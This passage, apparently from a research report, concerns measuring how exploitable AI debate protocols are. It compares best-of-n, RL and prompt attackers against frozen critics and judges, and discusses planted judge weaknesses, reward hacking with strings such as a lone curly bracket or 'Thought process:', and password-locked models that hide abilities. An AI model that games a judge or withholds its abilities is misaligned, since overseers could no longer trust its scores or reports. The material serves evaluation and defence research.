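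The number of steps is a poor measure of how thoroughly an attacker has searched, because the number of responses per step varies. These runs used 8,192 responses per step, sixteen times as many as the 512 in the Qwen debate project. A strategy with a probability of 0.0001 per response would appear in more than half of the larger steps, but in only about one in 20 of the smaller ones.

### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

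Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could recover abilities that they had hidden in models. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then fine-tuned it without the password. The model's performance with the password gave a known ceiling, so they could measure how far each method fell short, as researchers had done with exact best responses in poker.

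On most tasks that required long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on a weaker model's demonstrations never recovered all of it, no matter how many were used.

Critiquing faulty computer programs, the task closest to a critic's work in debate, was an exception. The model improved quickly when trained on reference critiques but never reached the ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because they had created the hidden skill with RL, which produced better critiques than imitation could.

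They also tried expert iteration and repeated rounds of DPO, using only a reward for correct answers. With about 26,000 to 32,000 attempts each, these methods recovered most of the ability to write and criticise programs. They did worse on competition mathematics because the locked model was imitating a small model that was very bad at such problems, so it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. A model locked into producing random text learned nothing.

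The contrast fits the waiting-time calculation, because a demonstration raises p directly. If one example raises p from 0.00000001 to 0.01, the strategy will appear about five times in the first 512 rollouts, rather than taking 195,000 steps on average to appear once. A few winning texts from a search, a person or an earlier run could therefore make a short RL attack much stronger.

But someone must already have found a winning strategy to demonstrate it. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can show how well a known strategy works against a new target, but it reveals little about strategies that nobody has found.

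These hidden abilities may also be unusually easy to recover, because most of the models learned to hide them in a brief round of fine-tuning, which later fine-tuning can often undo. Recovering an ability took two to four times as much data in small models that Greenblatt and colleagues had trained from scratch to hide it, although the total was still small. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, agree that further training easily unlocks password-locked models, and they built a model whose withheld answers are harder to recover.

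### Predicting a long run from a short one

If RL improved an attacker along a predictable curve, an experimenter could stop early and calculate where the run would have ended. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found such a curve for mathematics problems with checkable answers. After an amount of compute C, the average reward is

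R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the reward at the start and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. From three repeated runs, they estimated a margin of error of about two percentage points on the ceiling.

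The fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the results less stable. That is about 110 steps at the average pace of the largest run. An attack of a few dozen steps could therefore end before the predictable phase begins.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early results because the gain is close to (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B when C is much smaller than C_mid. A run with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can then look the same as one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint. The table compares two made-up attackers that start at a 50% win rate, both with B = 1.5.

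| Step | Ceiling 70%, midpoint at step 100 | Ceiling 90%, midpoint at step 159 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.6% | 51.7% |
| 50 | 55.2% | 56.0% |
| 400 | 67.8% | 82.0% |

At step 50, the difference is 0.8 points, which would take tens of thousands of debates to detect reliably. By step 400, it is 14 points.

Early results can also favour the wrong training method. Khatri and colleagues found that training with smaller batches and shorter answers did better at first but levelled off at lower performance. An experimenter who trains several attackers briefly and continues only with the leader might discard the one that would have become strongest.

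Cheng and colleagues tested predictions of performance on tasks outside the training data. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions were good on mathematics but less reliable on programming and planning. The best formula differed between the runs because one kept improving roughly with the logarithm of compute while the other levelled off. The logarithmic formula increasingly overestimated the second run's results.

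They also derived both formulas from a model in which RL shifts probability between existing strategies. The derivation assumes a single training problem and exact gradients, so training reinforces every successful strategy from the start, however rare it is. It therefore describes how a strategy spreads but not how long it takes to first appear.

That omission matters most for an attacker. Two frozen critics could respond identically to everything the proposer has written so far, even though one of them would lose every debate in which the proposer used a certain phrase, not yet tried. The proposer's training curves against the two critics would be identical so far, so any formula fitted to them would give the same prediction for both.

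The predictions held in the long mathematics runs, even though the model presumably discovered new strategies there too. The scores in those runs are averages over 1,000 problems, so if the model learns to solve different problems at different times, many small jumps add up to a smooth curve. A trick that fools a judge may instead work on nearly every problem at once, as fake commentary did for Kenton and colleagues, and averaging would then not smooth out the jump. Extrapolation should therefore work better for an attacker that is gradually improving its mathematics than for one that might discover such a trick.

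A predicted score isn't a lower bound, because no attacker has achieved it. If a proposer wins 58% of verdicts after 100 steps and the fitted curve approaches 70%, the lower bound is still 58%. The 70% is only a forecast for that training run.

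## Measuring how much an attacker misses

A lower bound is more useful if we know roughly how loose it is. In limit hold'em, researchers could measure how far other attackers fell short by comparing them with exact best responses. Nobody can compute a best response to a language model that writes free text, so experimenters have to estimate the shortfall indirectly. They can plant a weakness and check whether the attacker finds it, shrink the debate until they can compute an exact best response, extrapolate from small budgets, or compare attackers that work in different ways.

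### Planted weaknesses

An experimenter can plant a weakness by training or instructing a test judge to accept any solution that contains a certain kind of argument, called the trigger. The experimenter doesn't tell the attackers about the trigger, but can measure how often texts containing it win. A best response must win at least that often.

Suppose the judge accepts every solution with the trigger and gives every other solution an even chance. A best response wins 100% of verdicts. If the attacker's model uses the trigger with probability 0.000001, then 1,000 samples on one question include it with probability

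1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000 ≈ 0.001.

Best-of-1,000 therefore finds the trigger on 0.1% of questions and wins 50.05% of fresh verdicts, a shortfall of almost 50 points. An even chance of finding the trigger would require about 693,000 samples per question.

Repeating the test with more common triggers shows where each attacker starts to fail. The table gives the chance that the trigger appears at least once, for best-of-n on a single question and for an RL run of 200 steps with 512 debates per step. The last column gives the expected number of appearances in the RL run if the model's behavior doesn't change.

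| Base probability | Best-of-10 | Best-of-1,000 | RL run | Appearances in RL run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1,024 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% | 102 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 64% | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.7% | 0.1 |

The experimenter can compute the base probability of an exact phrase from the model's own token probabilities in a single pass, without sampling millions of texts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this method for specific harmful outputs. The method doesn't count other wordings of the same argument, so it understates how common a general kind of trigger is.

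Best-of-n can find a loophole that appears in only one sample, provided that the judge's score picks out that sample, but RL usually needs the loophole to appear many times. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured how many times, using judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. Some of these judges wrongly accept a lone curly bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

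Lyu and colleagues planted the habits in the attacker and left the judges' flaws unchanged. They took 2,000 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, replaced some with examples of 14 such patterns, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They then trained the model by RL against a frozen judge for 300 steps of 256 responses each.

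One judge accepted the curly bracket on 63% of problems. Against this judge, a model without planted habits produced the patterns only 5 times in 76,800 responses, and training never exploited them. With the habits planted, training exploited the same judge in all three runs on hard problems. Running only the first attack would have revealed no sign of this very large weakness.

A pattern had typically been rewarded several hundred times (between 234 and 804) before it began to take over. The number of steps needed was almost inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure, which is its base probability multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A trigger ten times rarer therefore took about ten times as long to exploit. The delay grows much faster with rarity than under the idealised training rule, where it grows only logarithmically. If the result carries over to debate, a 200-step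 run could fail to exploit a trigger with a base probability of 0.001, because the trigger would appear only about 100 times, which is too few. Best-of-1,000 would find the same trigger on 63% of questions.

Exposure also predicted which flaw the attacker would exploit first. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first exploited pattern had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. Testing a list of suspicious strings on the judge is therefore not enough to predict what the attacker will learn to exploit.

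Question difficulty also mattered. All the exploitation occurred on problems that the untrained model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems the judge already accepted most answers, so an accepted trick scored little above its group's average and training barely reinforced it. A planted-weakness test that uses only easy questions could make an RL attacker look worse than it is.

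In four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns and made the weaker one, which the judge accepted less often, more common. The weaker pattern took over first in all four runs. In three of them, the stronger pattern replaced it 10, 20 and 130 steps later. In the fourth, the stronger pattern disappeared from the model's outputs, and training ended with the weaker one, which the judge accepted on 61% of problems. The judge would have accepted the stronger pattern on 90%, so the trained attacker fell short by about 29 points. This shortfall was visible only because the stronger pattern had been planted.

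*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that puts the flaw in the judge. The attacker's reward combines the score of a clean judge with the score of a judge that has a known bias, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. The two scores are recorded separately, so an experimenter can see when the attacker starts to gain from the bias and how much of the reward comes from it.

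The first planted flaw should be so easy to find that any working attacker finds it. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer not written in the required box, and their RL setup began to exploit it at step 150. If an attacker fails such a check, we can't learn anything about real targets from its low scores on them.

Missing a planted weakness proves that an attacker has a blind spot, but an attacker that finds every plant, including the harder ones, may still have others. The designer chooses weaknesses that are easy to describe and detect, while a real debater's worst weakness might take a long argument or mathematical skill to exploit. A brief round of fine-tuning may also create a flaw that is unusually easy to find, just as the abilities it hid in the password experiments were unusually easy to recover.

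### Exact answers in small debates

If the rules limit the debaters to a short list of messages, an experimenter can compute the best response exactly. With 20 possible messages at each of three turns, there are 8,000 complete debates, and the judge can score them all.

In a smaller made-up case, the proposer chooses among three solutions, and a frozen critic chooses among three critiques with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the proposer's chance of winning.

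| Solution | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average against this critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The best response is to play B every time, which wins 58% of the time. A proposer that tests each solution only against the critique the critic uses most often would choose A and win two percentage points less often.

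Experimenters can run the attackers they use in free-text debates on such a game and measure each one's shortfall exactly. They can also change one part of an attacker and measure how the shortfall changes. Timbers and colleagues did this in two small games by replacing the lookup table in their learned attacker with a neural network. Against a player that acts at random, the share of the exact answer that the attacker recovered fell by about 14 percentage points in Leduc poker and by 3 in the bluffing game Liar's Dice. Since the target and the game stayed the same, the network probably caused most of the loss.

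However, a short list makes an important part of the attack too easy, because the attacker only has to choose a message rather than generate one, as it would in a free-text debate. Small debates therefore test planning and selection, while planted weaknesses better test whether the attacker can discover an attack.

The list can also be a pool of sampled texts, such as the 50 solutions with 50 critiques each that Arcadia Alignment used. If the critic picks at random from the pool's critiques, the solution with the highest average score is an exact best response within the pool.

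The pool reveals little about solutions outside it. Suppose an experimenter knows every win rate exactly, and none of the 50 sampled solutions wins more than 70% of its debates. If a share s of the model's solutions won more than 70%, 50 samples would miss them all with probability (1 − s)^50, which is 5% when s is 5.8%. So the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than 5.8% of the model's solutions win more than 70%. One in twenty of the model's solutions could still win every debate, and the calculation doesn't bound the win rates of texts that the model would almost never write.

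Arcadia Alignment estimated its sampling error by repeatedly drawing new sets of questions, solutions and critiques from those it already had. This is a standard way to measure how much a result depends on which samples are in the pool. But the new sets contain only texts already in the pool, so the confidence intervals can't account for a strategy that was never sampled.

### Extrapolating from smaller budgets

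A budget ladder runs the same attacker at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 samples, and extrapolates the curve of score against budget to budgets too large to run. The difference between the last measured score and the extrapolated one estimates what additional computation would add.

Jones and colleagues developed such a method to predict whether a model that behaved well in a small test would misbehave after deployment. Each prompt has some probability p of producing an unwanted output, and the method predicts the highest p among many more prompts than the test included. To apply the method to an attack on a debater, we can replace prompts with solutions and p with a solution's chance of winning.

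The method transforms each probability into −ln(−ln p) and fits a straight line to the ten highest values, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. In effect, it assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of solutions sampled multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 solutions typically wins 10% of verdicts against a strong critic and the best of 1,000 wins 20%. Then −ln p falls from 2.30 to 1.61, a factor of 0.70. With 10,000 solutions it would fall to 1.12, which predicts a win rate of 32%. The best of 100,000 should win about 46%.

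Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

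These probabilities were mostly tiny. In a smaller experiment with larger probabilities, which Jones and colleagues estimated by sampling each prompt repeatedly, the average error was about 17 percentage points. An error that large would hide most of the differences between attackers that debate experiments report. The method also helped only modestly in choosing between two models as the source of attacks. It picked the better one 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner.

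The fitted line can also be wrong for debates, because if it rises at all, it predicts that the win rate will approach 100% with enough samples. That prediction would fail if the critic and judge never let any proposer win more than 70% of the time, and the early scores might not show this limit.

Other work predicts how often at least one of several attempts at a question will succeed. For a single question, the chance that k independent attempts all fail falls exponentially with k. But the average failure rate over many questions often falls much more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to a small share of questions with very low success rates, which account for most of the remaining failures once the model has succeeded on the others. The power law did not hold for attacks on Llama 3 8B,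 because the attacks succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget and left no such group of hard cases.

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but extending a line through the first few points can predict a failure rate that is far too low. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten, and a straight line through these points predicts 0.5% at 1,000. The true figure is 5.1%, ten times higher, because the second term is small at first but shrinks slowly. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that straight-line fits to small samples sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They instead estimated how success rates vary between questions, using a flexible family of curves called beta distributions, and took more samples on the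 hardest questions. This gave better predictions on sets of mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests.

But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that no choice of curve can recover some of the missing information. Suppose an attacker tries one solution per problem and wins on half the problems. If every attempt has an even chance of winning, ten attempts per problem would succeed on 99.9% of problems. If the attacker always loses on half the problems and always wins on the rest, ten attempts would still succeed on only 50%. Adding more problems with one attempt each can't distinguish the two cases, but a second attempt at each problem can.

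More attempts reduce this ambiguity but don't eliminate it. Singh and Singh calculated the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with results from 16 attempts per question, even with unlimited questions. For Llama 3 70B on competition mathematics, the range was 0.003% to 7.6%, while data from 10,000 attempts per question gave 3.1%. With 64 attempts per question, the range narrowed to 3.1% to 3.2%. On a set of grade-school problems, the method of Kazdan and colleagues forecast a failure rate of 0.001% when the true rate was about 0.2%, with nearly all the failures coming from a single hard problem.

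All these forecasts assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers that learn from past attempts, which rules out prompt optimisers and RL. Forecasting attacks on a judge also requires a strict definition of success, such as winning most of a fresh set of verdicts, so that a single lucky verdict doesn't count.

Even a perfect extrapolation predicts only what the same attacker would achieve with more computation. The poker attacker that could only fold or call would score the same at every budget against the player that always calls, so the extrapolated shortfall would be zero.

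### Comparing unlike attackers

Running several attackers against the same target gives more direct evidence. Suppose an optimised prompt wins 58% of verdicts against a frozen critic, a short RL run wins 61% and best-of-100 wins 66%. The best response must then win at least 66%, so the prompt fell short by at least 8 points and the RL run by at least 5. Apart from sampling error, a large gap proves that the weaker attacker's lower bound was loose, even if the best response is unknown.

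A small gap is weaker evidence that all the attackers are close to a best response. They may all miss the same weakness, as the hand-written attacks on the repaired KataGo did, especially if they start from the same model or use the same prompt. Agreement is more convincing when the attackers fail for different reasons, such as best-of-n sampling, RL and a person who studies the target's mistakes. In poker, the learned attacker and local best response each gave a loose bound against a different simple player.

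Attackers that win on different problems can also be combined into a stronger one. Suppose one attacker usually wins on 60 of 100 problems and another on 50, with 40 in common. An attacker that picks the better of their two texts for each problem usually wins on 70. If the rules allow the combined attacker to test both texts on copies of the target and judge before choosing, it is legal and gives a valid bound.

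Picking the highest of several scores biases the reported win rate upward, for the same reason that reusing verdicts does in best-of-n sampling. If ten attackers all have a true win rate of 55% and each plays 200 debates, each score has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The highest of the ten will be about 5.4 points too high on average, so the experimenter would report a win rate of about 60%.

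To correct for this, the experimenter chooses the best-scoring attacker on one set of questions, then scores it again on questions not used in training or selection. If the chosen attacker wins 55% of 1,000 new debates, one per question, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and the experimenter can be 95% confident that its true win rate is above 52.4%. If there are several debates per question, the calculation must treat each question as a single unit, because debates on the same question tend to have similar results. Rescoring all ten attackers on the new questions and reporting the highest score would reintroduce the bias.

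### What an upper bound would require

Proving that no opponent can win more than 70% of the time against a frozen critic requires ruling out every legal strategy that might do better. A debate has too many possible texts to check one by one, so the proof would have to use some property of the critic and judge that limits how they respond to any text. No known method gives a useful guarantee of this kind for large language models reading unrestricted text, so the only certain upper bound is usually 100%.

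A useful upper bound is hard to find even for a single attacker that only samples repeatedly from a fixed model. Singh and Singh prove that if a share q of questions has no success in n independent attempts, then at least q^(k/n) will have none in k attempts. If a third of questions are unsolved after 16 attempts, this guarantees only that a share of at least about 10^−30 will remain unsolved after 1,000. The guarantee is this weak because all the questions might be equally difficult, in which case further attempts would soon solve every one.

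An upper bound is possible if the rules make the game small enough. For example, if proposers had to choose from a published list of arguments, an exhaustive calculation would give the exact worst case. That result would hold only while the system enforced the list, and a proposer limited to a list may be of little use for hard problems.

### What to report

Because a bound's looseness is unknown, readers need enough detail to judge how hard the experimenter searched. A report should first state what access the attacker had, including whether it was given the judge's instructions or the correct answer, whether it received scores or only verdicts, and whether it could query copies of the target during the final test. The report should also give the target's settings, such as the critic's word limit and the judge's prompt.

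The budget should count calls to the attacker, target and judge, training compute, and time people spent writing prompts. It should include failed attempts, because a score of 62% from the first attack tried suggests that stronger attacks may be easier to find than if the same score came after twenty weaker attempts. For trained attackers, a report should give the score for every random seed, since further runs might do even better if the best run scored far above the others.

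Singh and Singh recommend presenting three kinds of evidence separately: direct measurements, ranges consistent with the data, and forecasts from a fitted curve. For an attack on a debater, the direct measurement should be the held-out score with its confidence interval. Lyu and colleagues recorded some of their forecasts before the training runs that tested them, which prevents an experimenter from choosing the best-fitting formula after seeing the results.

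A made-up entry could read as follows:

An RL attacker won 62% of verdicts against the frozen critic on 1,000 new problems, with a 95% lower confidence limit of 59.5%. It had the judge's instructions but not the correct answers. Each of the five runs used 200 steps of 512 debates. On the problems used for selection, the runs scored 51, 52, 54, 61 and 63%. Best-of-100 scored 57% and an optimised prompt scored 53%. In tests with planted weaknesses, the same RL setup exploited a trigger with a base probability of 0.01 but missed one at 0.001.

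## Cost at equal budget and repeated measurement during training

Which attacker costs least depends on how many questions the experimenter wants to test. Best-of-n sampling needs no training but plays n debates on every question. A trained attacker may cost hundreds of dollars before its first test debate, but then needs only one debate per question. If the target is still training, every checkpoint is a new target, and the experimenter may have to start again with either method.

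### What two debate projects paid

For each question, Arcadia Alignment spent $500 on roughly 52,500 texts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, at just under one cent each, through Anthropic's service for bulk requests. Judging cost $3 for half an hour on an H200 graphics processor.

The $500 paid for many attacks, because a single tree gives results for every strength of proposer, critic and rebuttal. An attack on an ordinary critic in a debate without rebuttals would need 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, a total of 2,550 texts. At the same average price, these would cost about $24.

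The Qwen researchers estimate that training their 30-billion-parameter open model cost about $2.50 per step, or $250 for 100 steps. They assume that the debaters always write up to the 768-token limit, so that in a four-turn debate the model reads about 10,000 tokens, writes about 4,500 and trains on about 8,000. The prices per million tokens were $0.12 for reading, $0.30 for writing and $0.36 for training. The researchers' first estimates were too low by about a factor of ten because they left out the eight debates per question. They also warn that trying four configurations three times each costs about $3,000, and that a larger or newer model can easily increase the cost tenfold.

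These figures can't show whether selection or training costs less, because the models' prices differ so much. A text from the Qwen model cost about 0.04 cents, roughly a twenty-fourth of the price of one from Claude. The Qwen debaters also reasoned very briefly. Kenton and colleagues think the researchers limited the reasoning because the model had almost mastered the problems, so attacks on harder problems would probably need longer and more expensive texts.

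A full RL run can also cost far more than $250. Liu and colleagues' run used 64 GPUs for 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours. Arcadia Alignment's judging cost works out to about $6 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the run would have cost about $46,000, although the type of GPU may differ.

### When training becomes cheaper than sampling

A fair comparison needs one set of prices. Let F be the cost of training an attacker and c the cost of generating one debate. On Q questions, best-of-n costs Qnc and the trained attacker costs F + Qc. Selection is therefore the more expensive method once

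Q > F / (c(n − 1)).

Reading and writing for the 512 debates in one step of the Qwen project cost about $1.20, so c is about $0.0023. With F = $250 and n = 100, the break-even point is about 1,080 questions. It rises to about 11,900 for n = 10 and falls to about 107 for n = 1,000.

The table uses the same prices for several attackers. The costs for best-of-n include one fresh debate per question to score the selected text. The prompt optimiser's costs exclude the calls that rewrite the prompt.

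| Attacker | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt or saved checkpoint | $0.20 | $2 | $23 |
| Prompt optimised over 7,000 debates | $17 | $19 | $40 |
| Best-of-10 | $3 | $26 | $258 |
| Best-of-100 | $24 | $237 | $2,367 |
| 100 steps of RL | $250 | $252 | $273 |

An equal-budget comparison therefore depends on the number of test questions. With $250, the RL run could be compared with best-of-10 on 10,000 questions, best-of-100 on 1,000, or best-of-1,000 on 100. The 100-question test allows the strongest selection but gives the least precise result, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

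The break-even point depends less on token prices than one might expect, because every training debate requires the same reading and writing as a debate played for selection, plus a weight update. If updates were free, the 51,200 debates in a 100-step run would cost as much as best-of-100 on about 517 questions. Including the cost of updates roughly doubles the number of questions.

The break-even estimate of 1,080 questions leaves out the judge, which can be expensive if it reasons at length and votes eight times. Judging adds the same cost to every debate in both methods, so including it moves the break-even point down towards 517. The estimate also uses the price of self-play, which updates the model in both roles. An attack on a frozen critic updates only the proposer, on about 3,500 tokens per debate, so 100 steps would cost about $185 and the break-even point would be near 800 questions.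 But running three seeds triples both F and the break-even point, and failed configurations raise the break-even point further.

The formula also treats the two attackers as equally strong, although each can find weaknesses that the other misses. So even if one attack needs a smaller budget, the other is still worth running if its result could change the conclusion.

For very small games, neither method is worth using, because an exact best response is faster to compute. In the toy poker game Leduc, Timbers and colleagues computed one in 30 microseconds, while their learned attacker took 150 seconds, five million times as long. The same applies to a debate with a short list of permitted messages.

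### Measuring every checkpoint

To find out whether debate training is converging, researchers would need to estimate NashConv at many checkpoints and attack both roles at each. Twenty checkpoints, two roles and three random seeds make 120 attacks. At $250 each, the attacks would cost $30,000, or 120 times as much as the training run itself. Updating only the attacker's role would still leave the total at about $23,000.

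Much of this compute can be saved. A high score on fresh debates proves the target is exploitable, even if the attacker took little compute to train, while a low score may only mean that the attacker was weak. An experimenter can therefore try a low-compute attacker on every target first, and train new attackers only against the targets where it scores low.

Suppose we want to know which checkpoints let an opponent win more than 60% of verdicts. Twenty checkpoints with two roles each give 40 targets, and running best-of-10 on 1,000 questions costs about $1,030 for all 40. If best-of-10 clearly exceeds 60% against 24 targets, only the other 16 need trained attackers. Training three seeds for each costs $12,000, for a total of about $13,000.

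The experimenter can also run the seeds one after another and stop at the first success. If each run has a 50% chance of finding the weakness, this averages 1.75 runs per target instead of three.

Screening gives a yes-or-no result for each checkpoint, but its scores don't form a reliable curve. Trained attackers give tighter bounds than best-of-10, so checkpoints that passed the screen could look more exploitable than those that failed. To show a trend, the experimenter has to use the same set of attackers at every checkpoint.

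Testing fewer checkpoints saves money in proportion, but it may miss a weakness that appears and then disappears. Replaying existing attackers against the skipped checkpoints helps to catch such weaknesses. An attacker trained against the last of 20 checkpoints can play 1,000 debates against each of the other 19 for about $45 in total. In the KataGo arms race run by Tseng and colleagues, the attackers generally beat earlier versions of the program as well as the one they had trained against. But earlier attacks on KataGo had transferred poorly between versions, so a failed replay doesn't show that the earlier checkpoint was safe.

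Research on generative adversarial networks (GANs) supports using later opponents as well as earlier ones. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce realistic data and a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. Researchers monitor GANs with the duality gap, which is another name for NashConv in a two-player zero-sum game. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) describes a way to estimate the gap without training new opponents, by choosing the most damaging one from a set of saved networks. Choosing from both earlier and later networks generally worked better than choosing only from earlier ones. Like cross-play between debate checkpoints, this method misses any weakness that no saved opponent exploits.

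### Starting from the previous attacker

If neighbouring checkpoints have similar weaknesses, an attacker trained against one needs only a little more training to attack the next. Suppose the first attacker trains for 100 steps, and each of the next 19 starts from the previous attacker and trains for 20 more. At $2.50 per step, each role and seed costs $1,200. Two roles and three seeds cost $7,200, compared with $30,000 if every attacker trained from scratch for 100 steps.

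Tseng and colleagues trained their nine rounds of attackers this way. But an attacker may inherit its predecessor's habits, and three of the nine got stuck. Occasionally starting an attacker from an older or unrelated model provides a check. For example, the attacker that got KataGo to give away two stones had started from an early checkpoint.

Starting an attacker from the target's current opponent carries a different risk, because training may find no improvement even when one exists. The usual way to estimate a GAN's duality gap is to copy both players and train each copy for a fixed number of steps against the other player's frozen original. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) shows that this estimate can be zero when the players are not in equilibrium.

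The problem arises wherever the slope of a player's payoff is zero. Suppose an attacker has one adjustable number θ and a payoff of θ². At θ = 0 the slope is zero, so gradient training doesn't change θ and the measured gain is zero, although moving θ in either direction would increase the payoff. If the attacker instead starts at θ = 0.01 and training raises θ by 20% per step, θ passes 1 after 26 steps.

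Sidheekh and colleagues therefore add a small random change to each copy before training it. On simple artificial datasets, they compared training runs that converged with runs that diverged or ended with the generator producing too little variety. The estimates with and without the random change both settled near zero when training converged, but the one with the change was better at exposing the failures. The extra computation was minimal.

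A debate can stall in a similar way. If a critic wins every vote, a copy of the current proposer has nothing to learn from, and the measured gain is zero even if an unusual solution would win. Small random changes to a language model's weights might not produce that solution, so starting from a different prompt or model may work better.

Random changes also can't move an attacker out of a local optimum, because training brings it back. The perturbed estimate can therefore be near zero even when there is a large weakness far from the current strategy.

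### Learning a response to every target

Another way to avoid repeated training is to learn a single function that maps any target to a response. *ApproxED* trains such a function alongside the players' strategies and updates those strategies to reduce the gains the function finds.

For example, consider a game in which one player picks a number x and the attacker picks a number y, both between −1 and 1, and the first player receives xy from the attacker. The attacker's best response is y = −1 when x is positive and y = 1 when x is negative. If x changes sign during training, an attacker that stores only one value of y has to move it from one end of the range to the other, and the two players' choices can cycle. An attacker that learns y as a function of x can store both responses and switch between them immediately.

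The paper describes a second method, which keeps ten candidate responses for each player. The one that does best against the current strategy determines how that strategy should change. The better candidates learn faster, but all ten keep learning, because otherwise one early leader could prevent the rest from ever being useful.

Both methods did better than earlier ones in the paper's experiments, but the games were small. In two-player Kuhn poker, a game simpler than Leduc, 12 numbers describe a player's whole strategy. The GANs had hidden layers of only 32 units, or 256 for images of handwritten digits. When a strategy is a neural network, the response function takes the network's parameters as input. For the Qwen debater, it would have to take in 30 billion parameters and produce an attacker of similar size.

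The method also uses the gradient of the payoff with respect to each strategy, which is hard to obtain when the payoff is a vote on a written text. The paper does not prove convergence in general. Its partial argument requires that exploitability be convex in the strategies and that the learned responses be close to true best responses, which nobody can check for a debate.

The paper suggests, as future research, giving the response function samples of a strategy's behaviour instead of its parameters. In debate, a single attacker could face every checkpoint, adapting to each by reading a few of the critic's recent critiques before writing its solution. Keeping several candidate attackers would be simpler still, because they would never need to read the target's parameters. Playing 1,000 debates with each of ten attackers would cost about $23 per role and checkpoint at the Qwen project's prices.

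### How a fixed attacker suggests false convergence

Suppose the value of a game is 50%, and a fixed proposer wins 75% of verdicts against an early critic by adding fake commentary that approves its solution. The critic learns to point this out, and the same proposer wins 66%, 57% and 50% at three later checkpoints. If the proposer had instead declared the problem flawed, it would have won 70% at every checkpoint. A best response therefore still gains at least 20 points over the value of the game at the last checkpoint, even though the fixed proposer's fall to 50% looks like convergence.

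The curve can be misleading even if the critic was never trained against this attacker, because the critic could have learned the same defence from other training opponents that used the same trick.

If researchers use *ApproxED*'s learned responses to measure its own progress, they may underestimate how exploitable its strategies are. *ApproxED* trains the strategies to lower the gains that those responses achieve, and these gains never exceed the true NashConv. If the response function is too simple to represent a strong attack, training can bring the measured gains to zero while the strategies remain exploitable. Researchers would need a separate attacker that plays no part in training to detect this.

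In Go, the defences against the cyclic attack produced this pattern. The old attacker's win rate fell to zero, then recovered when Wang and colleagues trained it further. Even when KataGo examined 100,000 positions per move, the retrained attacker won 17.5% of 40 games. The defences still made some progress, because the attacker needed more compute to gain each point of win rate than it had against the undefended program. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more defensive training could raise the compute needed to exploit KataGo beyond what is practical. To track this progress, experimenters would have to record how much compute an attacker needs to reach a given win rate, as well as the win rate of one fixed attacker.

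Training a new attacker at each checkpoint can produce the same illusion if the attackers stop finding their first win. In the earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues attacked checkpoints of a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Their attacker learned to exploit the checkpoint at 50,000 training updates but not those at 100,000 or more, and repeated runs gave similar results. A reader who saw only these scores might conclude that the weakness had gone.

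Yet the program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so Stockfish at a higher level, which is freely available, would probably have been a better attacker than the one Timbers and colleagues trained. To give the attacker something to learn from, they suggest first training its network to predict the results of games between the agents, instead of starting it from random weights.

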